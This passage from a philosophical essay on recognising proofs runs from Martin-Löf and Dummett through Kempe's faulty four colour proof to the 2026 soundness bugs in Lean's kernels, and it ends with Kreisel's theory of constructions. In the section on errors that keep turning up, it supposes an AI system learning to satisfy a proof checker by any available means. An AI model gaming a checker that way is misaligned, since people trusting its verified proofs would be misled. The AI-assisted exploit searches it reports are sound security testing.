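In Martin-Löf's type theory, "c is a proof of A" has the same grammatical form as "3 is a natural number". Sundholm explains that a machine can decide whether an expression is a proof of a proposition by calculating with the signs alone. The expression must contain enough information for this, so a proof of "A and B" has to include the propositions A and B as well as the pair of proofs. A machine can also decide whether two expressions are equal by definition, as "2 + 2" and "4" are.

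The program that searches for pairs of primes would not pass as a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, since the rules only allow function definitions that guarantee a result for every input. To use the program as a proof, someone must first add the reasoning that shows the search always ends. So the machine can decide whether something is a proof because people have had to write much of the reasoning into it.

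Sundholm denies that this makes "c is a proof of A" a proposition, arguing that treating it as one leads to a regress of explanations. He takes it to be a judgement, and says the calculation takes place outside the theory, when one examines the theory's expressions as strings of signs. He also observes that the English word "proof" comes from the Latin for testing, while "demonstration" means making something evident by reasoning. The machine carries out a test, and whether this makes anything evident depends on whether somebody understands the rules it applies.

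In *Assertions and Their Justification*, the philosopher Maria van der Schaar describes this understanding for the rule that leads from A and B to "A and B". We see that the rule is correct because we know that a proof of "A and B" is a pair of proofs. If someone knows both premises and still refuses the conclusion, we can say only that they have not understood "and". She accepts that there is no further guarantee.

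A proof that the system is consistent would not provide a guarantee either. Martin-Löf points out in the Siena lectures that such a proof uses its own principles of reasoning, and that at some stage we have to convince ourselves that these are correct. Insight into the rules therefore comes before any formal result about them. One person also cannot have this insight for another. Van der Schaar quotes Martin-Löf's 1979 remark that "in the end, everybody must understand for himself."

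Insight can also fail. Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic alone, used an axiom called Basic Law V, which says roughly that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. He took it to be a law of logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it, and later admitted that it had never been as evident as his other axioms. Wittgenstein objected to Frege that if a proposition can be evident to us without being true, its being evident does not justify believing it. Van der Schaar replies that finding something obvious is a psychological fact, but to call it evident is to claim that anyone could come to see it, and such a claim can be mistaken. This explains how Frege could be wrong and why he had to withdraw the axiom, but it doesn't give anyone a way to tell at the time whether such a claim is mistaken.

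### Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem

Unlike Frege, whose mistake was in an axiom, Alfred Kempe made a mistake in a step of his argument. In 1879 he published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that regions with a common border have different colours (the four colour theorem). Mathematicians generally accepted the proof until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

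Kempe started from the fact that every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Suppose we remove such a region and four colours are enough for the smaller map. When we put the region back, it needs a colour that none of its neighbours has. If they use only three colours, it can take the fourth. Suppose instead that it has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it. Starting from the red neighbour, we collect every region we can reach by passing only through red and blue regions.

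- If this chain does not include the blue neighbour, swap red and blue throughout it. The red neighbour turns blue, and red is free for the region in the middle.
- If the chain does include the blue neighbour, it cuts off the green neighbour from the yellow one. Swapping green and yellow in the chain that starts from the green neighbour then frees green.

All of this is correct. If a region has five neighbours in four colours, one colour occurs twice, and in some cases Kempe needed two swaps to free that colour. Each swap is harmless by itself, but the first can change the regions that the second relies on. Heawood produced a map on which the two swaps together give adjacent regions the same colour. He still managed to adapt Kempe's argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

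This is a difficult case for recognisability. Kempe's readers understood the statement and had the whole argument, which was only a few pages long, so they did not need the extra time or memory that Dummett's phrase "in principle" allows for. According to the thesis, we can tell that a proof is a proof and that a faulty argument is not one, but for eleven years expert readers failed to tell that Kempe's argument was faulty.

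Martin-Löf used the history of the four colour theorem as an example in his Geneva lecture. Several people claimed the theorem and had to withdraw when errors were found, whereas Appel and Haken could ground their assertion, which made it correct for them to assert it. Kempe had asserted the same theorem, and it was true, but on this account he had no right to assert it. For Martin-Löf, the correctness of an assertion depends on its ground, and the notion of correctness comes before that of truth, because he explains "A is true" by saying what entitles someone to judge it. By the same standard, Appel and Haken's assertion would turn out to have been incorrect if someone found a serious gap in their argument.

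### "It was never a proof"

Defenders of recognisability can reply that Kempe's argument was never a proof, so it does not show that a proof can mislead us. They are right about the word "proof", since an invalid proof is not a kind of proof, just as counterfeit money is not a kind of money. In Sundholm's later terms, Kempe left a trace on paper, but nobody could follow it to a construction that covers the case of five neighbours. The reply also preserves the principle that if there is a proof of A, then A is true, since Kempe's argument is no exception to it.

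But suppose a mathematician in 1885 wants to know whether to believe the theorem. She can be certain that if Kempe's argument is a proof, the theorem is true, but this does not help her until she knows whether it is a proof. If she reads it as carefully as her colleagues did, she will conclude that it is, and reading it may seem to her exactly like reading a correct proof. We could later say, correctly, that she did not really recognise a proof because there was none, but we could say the same about any mistake of this kind. Since no mistake could count against the thesis, she cannot use it to judge how far to trust her own verdict.

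The reply is still useful because it identifies what can go wrong. Someone may have coloured ten thousand maps with four colours without making a mistake, and the next map might still need five. Someone who relies on a proof can be wrong only if the argument or its starting points contain a fault, which another reader can look for. Finding a fault is a reason to withdraw the claim to have proved the theorem, but not to conclude that the theorem is false.

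### Dummett's best answer

Dummett's best answer is that his argument from use requires only that people have a general ability to tell proofs from other things, not that they are infallible. Someone who can add will sometimes add wrongly, and others can point out the mistake. Heawood found Kempe's error by reading the same argument in which Kempe's other readers had missed it. By contrast, the realist's truths that lie beyond all proof would stay hidden however carefully anybody looked. This seems an adequate defence of recognisability as a claim about meaning. However, a mistake could go unnoticed for any length of time, so the defence does not settle what to believe in the meantime.

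Dummett's published reply to Sundholm is mostly about truth. He says that a constructive mathematician needs only the act of asserting and the notion of a warrant for it, where having a warrant means knowing that somebody has actually constructed a proof. He adds that we normally just recognise our grounds as warranting a judgement and make it, without first judging that the grounds are good. He also allows that a person may be lucky and assert something true without a warrant, as Kempe did. But Kempe thought he had a warrant, and Dummett's account does not explain how he could have found out that he had none.

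Dummett also questions whether Sundholm can separate objects from acts so neatly. A house is an object and building it is an act, but there are no unbuilt houses, whereas Sundholm seems to need constructions that nobody has carried out. Sundholm relies on three grades of existence that he takes from Martin-Löf. A proof of A is logically possible once we have said what would count as one, really possible if somebody could find it, and actual once somebody has. On this view, Waring's conjecture, a statement about sums of powers, was not actually true until David Hilbert proved it. Its potential truth, which corresponds to a really possible proof, is timeless, so Sundholm thinks it makes no sense to ask whether it held before Hilbert. Dummett replies that he does not understand what "really possible" means, and suspects that Sundholm has reintroduced realism. Whoever is right, a proof that could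 be found but hasn't been gives no one a reason to believe its conclusion.

Sundholm and Dummett also disagree about machines. Sundholm attributes recognisability to calculation with signs. Dummett did not believe that we can in general recognise proofs this way, and he called the ideal of doing so without understanding "a fantasy". So for Dummett, a program that accepts a derivation has not recognised a proof in the sense his thesis requires.

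### What compels assent

In *Truth and proof in intuitionism* (Prawitz, 2012), Prawitz says that people do not normally doubt that proof is an epistemic notion, one that concerns knowledge, though they disagree about whether truth is. He has long asked why someone who accepts the premises of a valid inference is compelled to accept its conclusion. It is not enough that the inference never leads from truth to falsehood, and Piccolomini d'Aragona quotes an example from Sundholm that shows why. A standard set theory has finitely many axioms, which can be joined into one long statement. The prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, follows from that statement. A one-step inference from the axioms to the theorem therefore cannot lead from truth to falsehood, but nobody learns anything about primes by making it.

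On Prawitz's account, to infer something is to perform an operation on one's grounds for the premises. A person who has a ground for A and a ground for B can combine them into a ground for "A and B". Given what "and" means, nothing more is needed, so the person cannot refuse the conclusion without giving up a premise or misunderstanding the word. An inference is valid if the operation turns grounds for the premises into a ground for the conclusion. The leap from the axioms to the prime number theorem comes with no such operation. Kempe did offer one, a pair of swaps meant to turn a colouring of the smaller map into a colouring of the whole, but it does not always work. His readers may have felt compelled to accept his conclusion, but on Prawitz's account they were not, because the force of an inference depends on what the operation achieves and not on how certain anyone feels.

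If a proof is a chain of valid inferences, and a valid inference is one fit to appear in a proof, the definitions are circular and neither notion explains the other. Piccolomini d'Aragona reports that both Prawitz and Martin-Löf raised this problem, and that Sundholm proposed a solution, which is to justify an inference by assuming that somebody knows the premises and showing that this person can then make the conclusion evident. Martin-Löf (2016), in *Judgement and Inference*, likewise takes immediate inference as prior and explains demonstration in terms of it.

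This puts the definitions in order, but each reader must still see that the immediate inferences are correct. A proof can compel belief only in those who carry out its inferences with understanding. Most people who believe the four colour theorem have never done this. They believe it because the mathematicians and programs that checked it are reliable.

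## The view that a checked proof is strong but empirical evidence

People who believe the four colour theorem because others have checked it are in much the same position as someone who believes they have a fever because of a thermometer reading. Thermometers are usually right, and we know from experience roughly how often. On this view, a check is a measurement. A checker's acceptance of a derivation is evidence that the derivation is correct, and the evidence is stronger the more rarely the checker accepts incorrect ones. Philosophers disagree about whether our reasons for trusting checks come from observing the world, though almost everyone accepts that checks can go wrong. If the reasons do come from observation, the resulting belief is empirical.

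### Hume on fallible reasoners

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", including knowledge gained by mathematical demonstration. The rules of arithmetic are certain, but the people who apply them make mistakes. So whenever we reach a conclusion, we should also judge how likely it is that we reasoned correctly, and we can judge this only from our experience of past successes and failures.

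Hume thought that mathematicians already behave like this. They do not fully trust a new result at first. Their confidence grows each time they go through the proof, and grows further when their friends approve and scholars in general accept the result. He argued that even a very short step, such as adding two small numbers, is not certain. His reason was that a long sum consists of such additions, so if each were certain, the total would be too, and nobody is certain of a long total.

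Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million lines. Someone who misjudged one line in a million, at random, would have about a two-in-a-million chance of reading 13 million lines without a mistake.

Hume then argued that our estimate of our own reliability might also be wrong, so we need to estimate how reliable that estimate is, and so on without end. He thought that each new doubt reduces our original confidence until none is left, and that we keep our beliefs only because human nature does not let us follow the argument through.

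The usual objection is that doubting an estimate does not always lower it. Suppose a mathematician thinks that 90% of her proofs are correct, then realises that the true figure is equally likely to be 85% or 95%. The probability that her next proof is correct is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95, which is still 90%. Even if every further doubt did lower her confidence, her confidence would not have to fall to zero. If the first doubt leaves 90% of it, the second leaves 99% of the remainder, the third 99.9%, and so on forever, she keeps about 89% of her original confidence.

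This stops the regress, but a mathematician who knows that she makes mistakes still should not be certain of a proof just because she has checked it. She can be more confident of the theorem than of the proof, though. If A is the theorem, D is the event that the proof is correct, and the axioms are true, then

P(A) = P(D) + P(not D) × P(A given not D).

Someone in 1885 who thought Kempe's argument was 90% likely to be correct, and the theorem 50% likely to be true if the argument was wrong, should have been 95% confident in the theorem.

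### The computer proof of the four colour theorem

Appel and Haken kept Kempe's general plan, but where he used a region with at most five neighbours, they used a long list of map fragments, at least one of which must occur in every map. They showed that none of these fragments can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. In his talk *Proof Assistants*, the computer scientist Paulson (2017) recalls that a computer checked nearly 2,000 cases, and adds, "Mathematicians hate such proofs!"

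The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko gave a reason for this dislike in his 1979 paper "The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance". He held that a proof is normally convincing, formalisable and surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it and see that it is correct. Appel and Haken's proof convinced mathematicians, and they thought it could be formalised. But nobody had surveyed the part done by computer, and probably nobody could. Mathematicians accepted that part because they believed that a program had run properly on a reliable machine. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem mathematicians knew a posteriori, that is, through experience.

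Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician. Simon is a genius who first gives proofs his colleagues can follow, and later announces results they cannot check. They come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. We have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but our reasons are still empirical.

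Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected in 1980 that people who calculate by hand also rely on empirical beliefs, for instance that they have not miscopied a figure. If so, the four colour theorem was not the first theorem whose proof relied on such beliefs. This is a good objection to Tymoczko's claim of novelty, but it makes more of mathematics empirical and so returns us to Hume's view.

Mathematicians later checked the whole proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The computer still has to go through the cases, so the proof is no more surveyable than before. But readers now have to trust a general-purpose checker that many people have used for other proofs, instead of programs written for this one theorem.

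### Belief as a social process

Also in 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis published "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs". They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, questioned it, simplified it, and used the result in their own work, where a mistake would probably have caused trouble.

One of their examples concerns two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and although each had every reason to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. When a third group found another proof that supported the Americans, mathematicians moved to their side, weighing the proofs as scientists weigh experiments.

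The paper opposed the plan to prove computer programs correct by formal derivation. It argued that such derivations are so long and dull that nobody would read, discuss or reuse them, and so nobody would have much reason to believe them. Proof checkers partly answer this objection. Few people read a derivation of a million lines, but many people use the checker, examine its code and try to break it. The social process still happens, but it is directed at the checker. This raises the question, which Granville (2023) asks in *Accepted proofs*, of whether anyone can verify the claims of an automated prover.

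Pelc also thinks confidence in theorems comes from a social process, but he imagines one that is partly automated. Every paper would come with derivations of at most 1,000 steps. A public program would check them, and each accepted theorem would get a number that later derivations could cite. Three of his five conditions for believing such a theorem concern the program, the hardware and the assistant who reports the result, and we learn about these from experience.

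Pelc says the chain is only as strong as its weakest link, but it can be somewhat weaker, because any link may break. The probability that at least one condition fails is at most the sum of the conditions' separate probabilities of failing, whether or not the failures are independent. If each of the five conditions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is at most 5 in 1,000.

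Pelc's own conclusion was negative, because nobody knew whether ordinary theorems have derivations short enough to carry out. Lean is rather like his imaginary archive, since a proof can cite earlier theorems without repeating their derivations. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows that this can work even for a very hard theorem.

### Burge's reply

In "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that relying on a computer need not make a belief empirical. He distinguished what makes a belief possible from what justifies it. Someone who works through a long proof has to see the page and remember earlier lines. But if the last line follows from line 12, then line 12 and the reasons for it justify the last line. Memory keeps line 12 available, but the justification doesn't include the premise that the reader remembers proving it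 and usually has a good memory.

Burge thinks we can rely on other people in a similar way. When somebody tells us something we understand, we may accept it unless we have a reason not to. We need to hear the words, but we do not need evidence that the speaker is reliable. He extends this to computers. When a machine presents us with an intelligible result, we may presume that it comes from a source guided by reason, even if that reason belongs to the people who built the machine. A belief based on a computer proof can then be justified a priori, meaning that experience is not part of the justification, and still be false.

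If Burge is right, Hume's argument shows that mathematical beliefs are uncertain but not that they are empirical. However, the entitlement lasts only while there is no particular reason for doubt. Someone who learns that a certain version of a checker accepts false proofs has such a reason. To remove it, she needs ordinary empirical evidence about which version checked her theorem and whether that version had the fault. The source of a proof can also be a reason for caution. The Lean Language Reference puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends its strictest checks for them. Burge's reply seems convincing for a mathematician who trusts a colleague or a calculator in the ordinary way, but it helps much less in deciding whether to accept a surprising result from an unknown source.

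### How proof checkers limit what we must trust

In a proof assistant, a statement counts as a theorem only if the kernel accepts its proof, so a mistake in the commands that search for missing steps cannot cause an invalid proof to be accepted as long as the kernel works.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, describes how Robin Milner achieved this about half a century ago. Milner designed the programming language ML so that theorems could form a protected type of data, which only the functions for the rules of inference can create. The rest of the program can call these functions in any order and does not need to store the derivation. Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, still prefers this design.

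Lean does store the derivation. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by ammkrn, who wrote the independent checker Nanoda, explains that Lean translates whatever the user writes into a much simpler language, and the kernel checks the result. Lean can also export the proof to a file for a separate program to check.

Using more than one checker reduces what we have to trust. ammkrn suggests picturing the checkers as overlapping circles, where the user only has to trust that the area common to all of them has no soundness problem. Every checker depends on Lean's logic being sound, and on hardware and an operating system. Checkers usually also rely on somebody else's code for handling very large numbers.

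A checker can also be proved correct. Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, presented the first complete alternative to the official checker for the current version of Lean. He wrote it in Lean so that he could state and prove theorems about it. It was 20% to 50% slower than the official checker and could check all of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers: Nanoda, Lean4Lean and the newer con-leche and con-ron. The AI system Claude wrote con-leche and proved it consistent under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is roughly a collection of sets that makes all the accepted statements true together. No collection of sets makes a contradiction true, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if the set theory is consistent. De Moura adds that con-leche can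 check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The official kernel checked this consistency proof, which looks circular because a faulty kernel could accept a false proof. But the proof would have to exploit the fault, and an honest attempt to prove something else is unlikely to do so by accident. A bigger worry is that the proof is about con-leche's code, while the computer runs a compiler's output. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. De Moura thinks it very unlikely that the compilers for both languages contain the same error.

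### Soundness errors found in 2026

The worst kind of error in a checker lets it accept a proof of a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so one such error can "prove" anything. Programmers call such errors soundness bugs, although the fault is usually in the program and not in the logic. Paulson mentions that people have found them in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Several of those in Rocq came from how its kernel handles recursive functions, which are defined in terms of themselves.

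In March 2026 Stérin used the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 to search for more. The search found seven proofs of a contradiction in Rocq, three across two independent Lean checkers, and none in Lean's official kernel.

By July, people were finding errors in the official kernel too. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the error, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat.

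Three days after that release, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and both Lean and Nanoda accepted it, but it was invalid.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited two unrelated errors. Lean's kernel left one part of certain complicated definitions unchecked. Nanoda checked that part but lacked a different check, so it wrongly accepted what the disproof contained there. The copy of Nanoda was a week old, and its developers had already corrected the error. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and Lean's developers had a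 fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) warned that the kernel error could also defeat comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and found further mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the two repairs from July. Five of the twelve corrected soundness errors, one corrected a possible soundness error, and most of the rest were precautions. Only two of the soundness errors could get past comparator, and only if its user did not also run an external checker such as Nanoda.

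The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026) describes more repairs. OpenAI's models had found an error in how the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons, and an AI agent used it to produce two different proofs of a contradiction. Nanoda rejected both, but Nanoda and the official kernel accepted another false proof based on a different error. The developers believed Lean4Lean did not have that second error. The release also dealt with a fault in memory management and known bugs in the library that Lean uses for large numbers. Checkers that do not use those components were not affected by these problems.

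The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of problem. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) gives a proof of a few lines that gets Lean's usual marks of approval. The error came from compiled code, not the kernel. Lean allows a proof to include the result of running such code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation but requires trusting the compiler. When compiled, one function for splitting text gave a different answer from the one its definition required, and the two answers together make a contradiction.

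A careful reader could have noticed the problem, because Lean's command for listing axioms showed that the proof relied on an extra one. One of Lean's developers proposed a fix for the more serious part about 90 minutes after the report, and the fix was in the code about three hours after the report. The remaining mismatch took five days to fix.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose that 1 in 10 of the derivations that people submit are incorrect. A checker accepts all of the correct ones and 1 in 1,000 of the incorrect ones. The probability that an accepted derivation is incorrect is then

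(0.1 × 0.001) / (0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9),

or about 1 in 9,000. Now add another checker with the same error rate. If the errors are independent, both checkers accept an incorrect derivation with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million, and the probability that a derivation accepted by both is incorrect falls to about 1 in 9 million. The extra checker has made the evidence a thousand times stronger.

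Two checkers' errors are independent if one checker's accepting an incorrect derivation doesn't change the probability that the other will accept it. Errors can fail to be independent even if different people wrote the checkers in different languages. Suppose 1% of incorrect derivations involve a part of the system that is hard to program correctly, and each checker accepts 1 in 10 of those and no other incorrect derivations. Each checker still has an error rate of 1 in 1,000. But both accept an incorrect derivation with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the probability if their errors were independent. The probability that a derivation accepted by both is incorrect is now about 1 in 90,000, so the extra checker makes the evidence only ten times stronger.

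Inductive types seem to be such a part of Lean. They define a kind of object by how it can be built, as every natural number can be built by starting from 0 and repeatedly adding 1. Several of the errors found in July and August concern inductive types, including the one behind the Collatz disproof. Lean4Lean had that error too, because its code for inductive types is adapted from the official code, so running Lean4Lean as well would not have caught it.

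Nanoda's error was unrelated to Lean's, but a single file exploited both. The calculation requires the two acceptances to be independent, and unrelated errors do not guarantee this. The error rates above describe derivations that contain ordinary mistakes, so they do not apply when somebody is looking for a derivation that both checkers will accept.

A deliberate search can find a file that both checkers wrongly accept if one exists, however rarely an honest mistake would produce it. Suppose that at any given time each checker has an exploitable error with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and that one file can exploit both errors. Then such a file exists with probability 1/4. Even if both checkers wrongly accept only one random attempt in a million, a program that makes a million independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

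De Moura reports that Kumar thinks the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of Nanoda's error. Breitner suggested instead that models strong enough to find the Lean error had only just become available. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because it took an error in each checker for both to accept a false proof, but that users need the latest version of both. He is right that the extra checker made the false proof harder to construct. But the August proof that both programs accepted suggests that keeping them up to date will not always be enough.

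Paulson is more doubtful. In his post of 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case the first breaks down, then finding that the spare does not work either. Two days later de Moura reported that Nanoda had caught all the further errors that Selsam found. This does not quite answer Paulson, since Selsam was already looking for errors and Nanoda did not expose a proof that people had believed. But anyone who also ran Nanoda would have had some protection.

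Paulson would rather put less into the kernel. Set theory and simple type theory start from a few principles, and with enough work one can define recursive functions and data structures from them. The kernel then needs no special rules for these, and a mistake in defining them cannot cause a contradiction. For users whose main concern is soundness, he recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, which have had fewer soundness bugs than Isabelle, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

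De Moura defends stored proofs by arguing that an attacker can bypass the rest of the program by writing files directly or changing the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to be able to check the proof in a separate process. One could reasonably want both a smaller logic, which leaves less room for errors in the kernel, and a stored proof, which can be checked on a machine that the proof's author cannot interfere with.

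### Errors fixed within hours, or errors that keep turning up

The events of 2026 can be read as a success for proof checkers. Developers fixed the Collatz error an hour after hearing of it, whereas Kempe's mistake lasted eleven years. De Moura stresses that the error was in the program, not in Lean's theory. An ordinary user could not have run into it by accident, because the part of Lean that processes users' input would have rejected the faulty definition before it reached the kernel. None of these reports describes a theorem that mathematicians had accepted in good faith and then had to give up.

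But the hour is counted from the report, not from when the error entered the program. The compiler problem that Trail of Bits found affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and the speed of the repair doesn't show how many similar problems are left. Stérin's search found nothing in Lean's official kernel in March, yet by late August other people had found at least half a dozen soundness errors there. Unless most of these were introduced after March, the March result is better evidence of the search's limits than of the kernel's soundness.

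How much this matters depends on who wrote the proof. A mathematician who formalises her own theorem is very unlikely to trigger one of these errors by chance, so the record should reassure her. Someone who receives a proof from a stranger, or from an AI system that may have learned to satisfy the checker by any means available, should worry more about errors that a determined search could find. A quick repair helps that person only if they check the proof again afterwards. A false proof that passed on 27 July could fail two days later because the checker had been repaired, even though the mathematics was the same. In this respect checking a proof is like taking a measurement, where repairing the instrument can change the result.

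Verified checkers should leave fewer errors to find. De Moura expects any that remain in con-leche to be mostly in Lean's compiler and the supporting code that runs with it. Developers are also simplifying the official kernel, and Breitner makes the same changes to con-leche and updates its consistency proof to match. But formal proofs are growing quickly: Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, one recent project has over 50 million, and some mathematicians propose libraries of more than a billion. De Moura says the current method of running external checkers will not scale to that size. Until a better method exists, users of the largest libraries may have to rely on the official kernel alone.

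## Proof as a decidable predicate, and the contradiction it leads to

A proof checker applies a decidable predicate to derivations in one formal system. In the early 1960s Georg Kreisel looked for a similar predicate for intuitionistic proofs in general. It had to decide every candidate, because a proof must be recognisable as one, and anything it accepted as a proof of a statement had to guarantee that the statement was true. In 1968 Nicolas Goodman showed that the most natural theory of such a predicate is inconsistent. Logicians disagree widely about which of the theory's assumptions to give up.

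### Kreisel's theory of constructions

Kreisel published his theory of constructions in 1962 and revised it in 1965. Goodman developed his own versions in his 1968 dissertation and a 1970 paper. Alfred Tarski had explained the logical words of classical mathematics in terms of sets, and Kreisel wanted to explain those of intuitionistic mathematics in terms of constructions. Sundholm compares this with the attempt by Frege and others to derive mathematics from logic. They defined mathematical concepts in logical terms, whereas Kreisel tried to define the logical words themselves.

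The explanation would be circular if the simplest proofs already had conclusions containing "if" or "not". Kreisel therefore started from proofs of simple statements saying that some decidable property holds of every object. He took it as a fundamental principle that we recognise a proof of such a statement when we see one.

In Goodman's formulation, everything the theory describes is a construction, and a construction can be a proof, a function or both. One can pair two constructions, define new functions, and apply any construction to any other, including itself. A property is a function that returns true or false. The distinctive ingredient is a proof operator, π, which takes a property s and a construction t:

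π(s, t) = true if t is a proof that s(x) = true for every x, and π(s, t) = false if it is not.

The formulas of the theory are equations between such expressions. The theory has no symbols for "and", "if" or "all", so Goodman called it "type- and logic-free". A property s can contain π, so the theory can express statements about proofs, and those statements can have proofs too.

Kreisel then used π to define proof of an ordinary mathematical statement, following the BHK clauses. Some clauses are easy. For example, to decide whether a pair proves "A and B", one checks whether its first member proves A and its second proves B.

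### Why implication needed a second clause

Under the BHK clause, a function f proves "if A then B" when it turns every proof of A into a proof of B. For one particular x, we may be able to decide whether x proves A and whether f(x) proves B. But x could be any construction, so the condition on f, like Goldbach's conjecture, is a claim that each of infinitely many objects has a decidable property. We have no reason to expect a procedure that settles all such claims. The clauses for "not" and "all" raise the same problem.

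The clause also looks circular. Kreisel observed that some natural proofs of A first prove "if A then B" and then prove that A follows from this implication. The proofs of A that f must handle may therefore contain proofs of "if A then B", which is what the clause was supposed to explain. Logicians call a definition impredicative if it defines a member of a collection by referring to the whole collection. This is harmless in "the largest number in {1, 2, 3}", because we already have the three numbers, but intuitionists don't think there is a finished collection of all proofs.

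Dean and Kurokawa trace this objection to a 1933 lecture by Gödel. Van Atten (2017), in *Predicativity and parametric polymorphism of Brouwerian implication*, argues that Gödel instead objected that "all proofs" is too vague because no finite procedure generates them. Van Atten thinks the charge of circularity may have first appeared in print in 1956, in Sigekatu Kuroda's review of a book by Heyting.

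Kreisel solved the problem of deciding what proves "if A then B" with what is now known as the second clause. It requires a proof to be a pair (q, f), where f is a function that should turn any proof of A into a proof of B, and q is a proof that it does. Let s be the property that holds of y when either y does not prove A or f(y) proves B. If we can decide what proves A and what proves B, then s is decidable, and we can check the pair by computing π(s, q) to determine whether q proves that s holds of every y. Since π is decidable, we can decide what proves a statement of any complexity.

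The idea is much older than Kreisel. Euclid constructs an equilateral triangle by drawing two circles, then proves that the three sides are equal. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) calls the idea the "Proclus–Kreisel principle", partly after Euclid's ancient commentator Proclus, and explains why only some clauses need the addition. A proof of "A and B" is correct if its parts are correct, but a general method needs a separate proof that it always works. The program that searches for pairs of primes, for instance, lacks such a proof.

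Sundholm points out that Heyting never included a second clause in his explanations. Textbooks included it for a time, but by the mid-1980s most logicians had turned against it. Dean and Kurokawa collect the main objections. Jean-Yves Girard wrote that the addition "settles nothing". Prawitz thought it would lead to an infinite regress, presumably because if f needs a proof q that it works, q might need a further proof that it is a proof, and so on. Michael Beeson objected that we should explain proofs of complicated statements through proofs of simpler ones, but q is a proof about all proofs of A, so its conclusion may be more complicated than either A or B. He also objected to treating "p is a proof of A" as a mathematical statement on the same level as A.

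Kreisel has an answer to the regress, at least for checking. Since π decides whether q is a proof, nobody needs another proof to show that it is. But the theory does not explain how π decides this. The second clause reduces recognising proofs of complicated statements to recognising proofs of Kreisel's basic statements, which he assumed we can do. So Girard's remark is too dismissive, though he is right that the clause leaves the hardest question open.

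### Three principles about proof

Write "p : A" for "p is a proof of A". The paradox concerns three principles, each of which seems plausible.

- **Decidability.** For every p and A, either p : A or not p : A. In Goodman's theory, this means that π always returns true or false, even though other expressions may have no value.
- **Explicit reflection.** If p : A, then A. The theory also allows this with a variable: if x : A, then A, whatever x is. In that form it amounts to general reflection, the principle that if there is any proof of A at all, then A.
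- **Internalisation.** If the theory establishes A, then there is some construction c for which it establishes c : A.

Decidability expresses recognisability, and reflection expresses the guarantee that what has a proof is true. Kreisel called explicit reflection "obvious on the intended interpretation". Internalisation also seems obvious, since whoever has just proved A has a proof of A. Kurokawa (2015) explains in *On the interpretation of HPC in the Kreisel-Goodman Theory of Constructions* that there was also a technical reason for including internalisation. When the theory shows that a function f turns proofs of A into proofs of B, internalisation supplies the q that the second clause requires.

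### Montague's paradox

A simpler paradox needs only reflection, internalisation and a sentence that refers to itself. Richard Montague published it in 1963, though John Myhill had found it earlier. Let P(A) mean that A is provable by any correct means, not just in one formal system. A method of Gödel's produces, for any theory with a little arithmetic, a sentence D that the theory proves equivalent to "D is not provable".

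1. D if and only if not P(D). (This is how we chose D.)
2. If P(D), then D. (Reflection.)
3. Not P(D). (If P(D) held, line 2 would give D, and line 1 would then give not P(D).)
4. D. (From lines 1 and 3.)
5. P(D). (Internalisation, applied to line 4.)

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. D resembles the sentence U that Gödel constructed for a system S, but U is only about derivability in S. A consistent S cannot derive the instance of reflection needed for line 2, so the argument does not produce a contradiction in S. The argument does produce a contradiction when P covers every correct proof, including the one we have just given.

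### The Kreisel-Goodman paradox

Goodman's version is about particular proofs and so uses the operator π. It relies on a property T that satisfies the following equation for every x:

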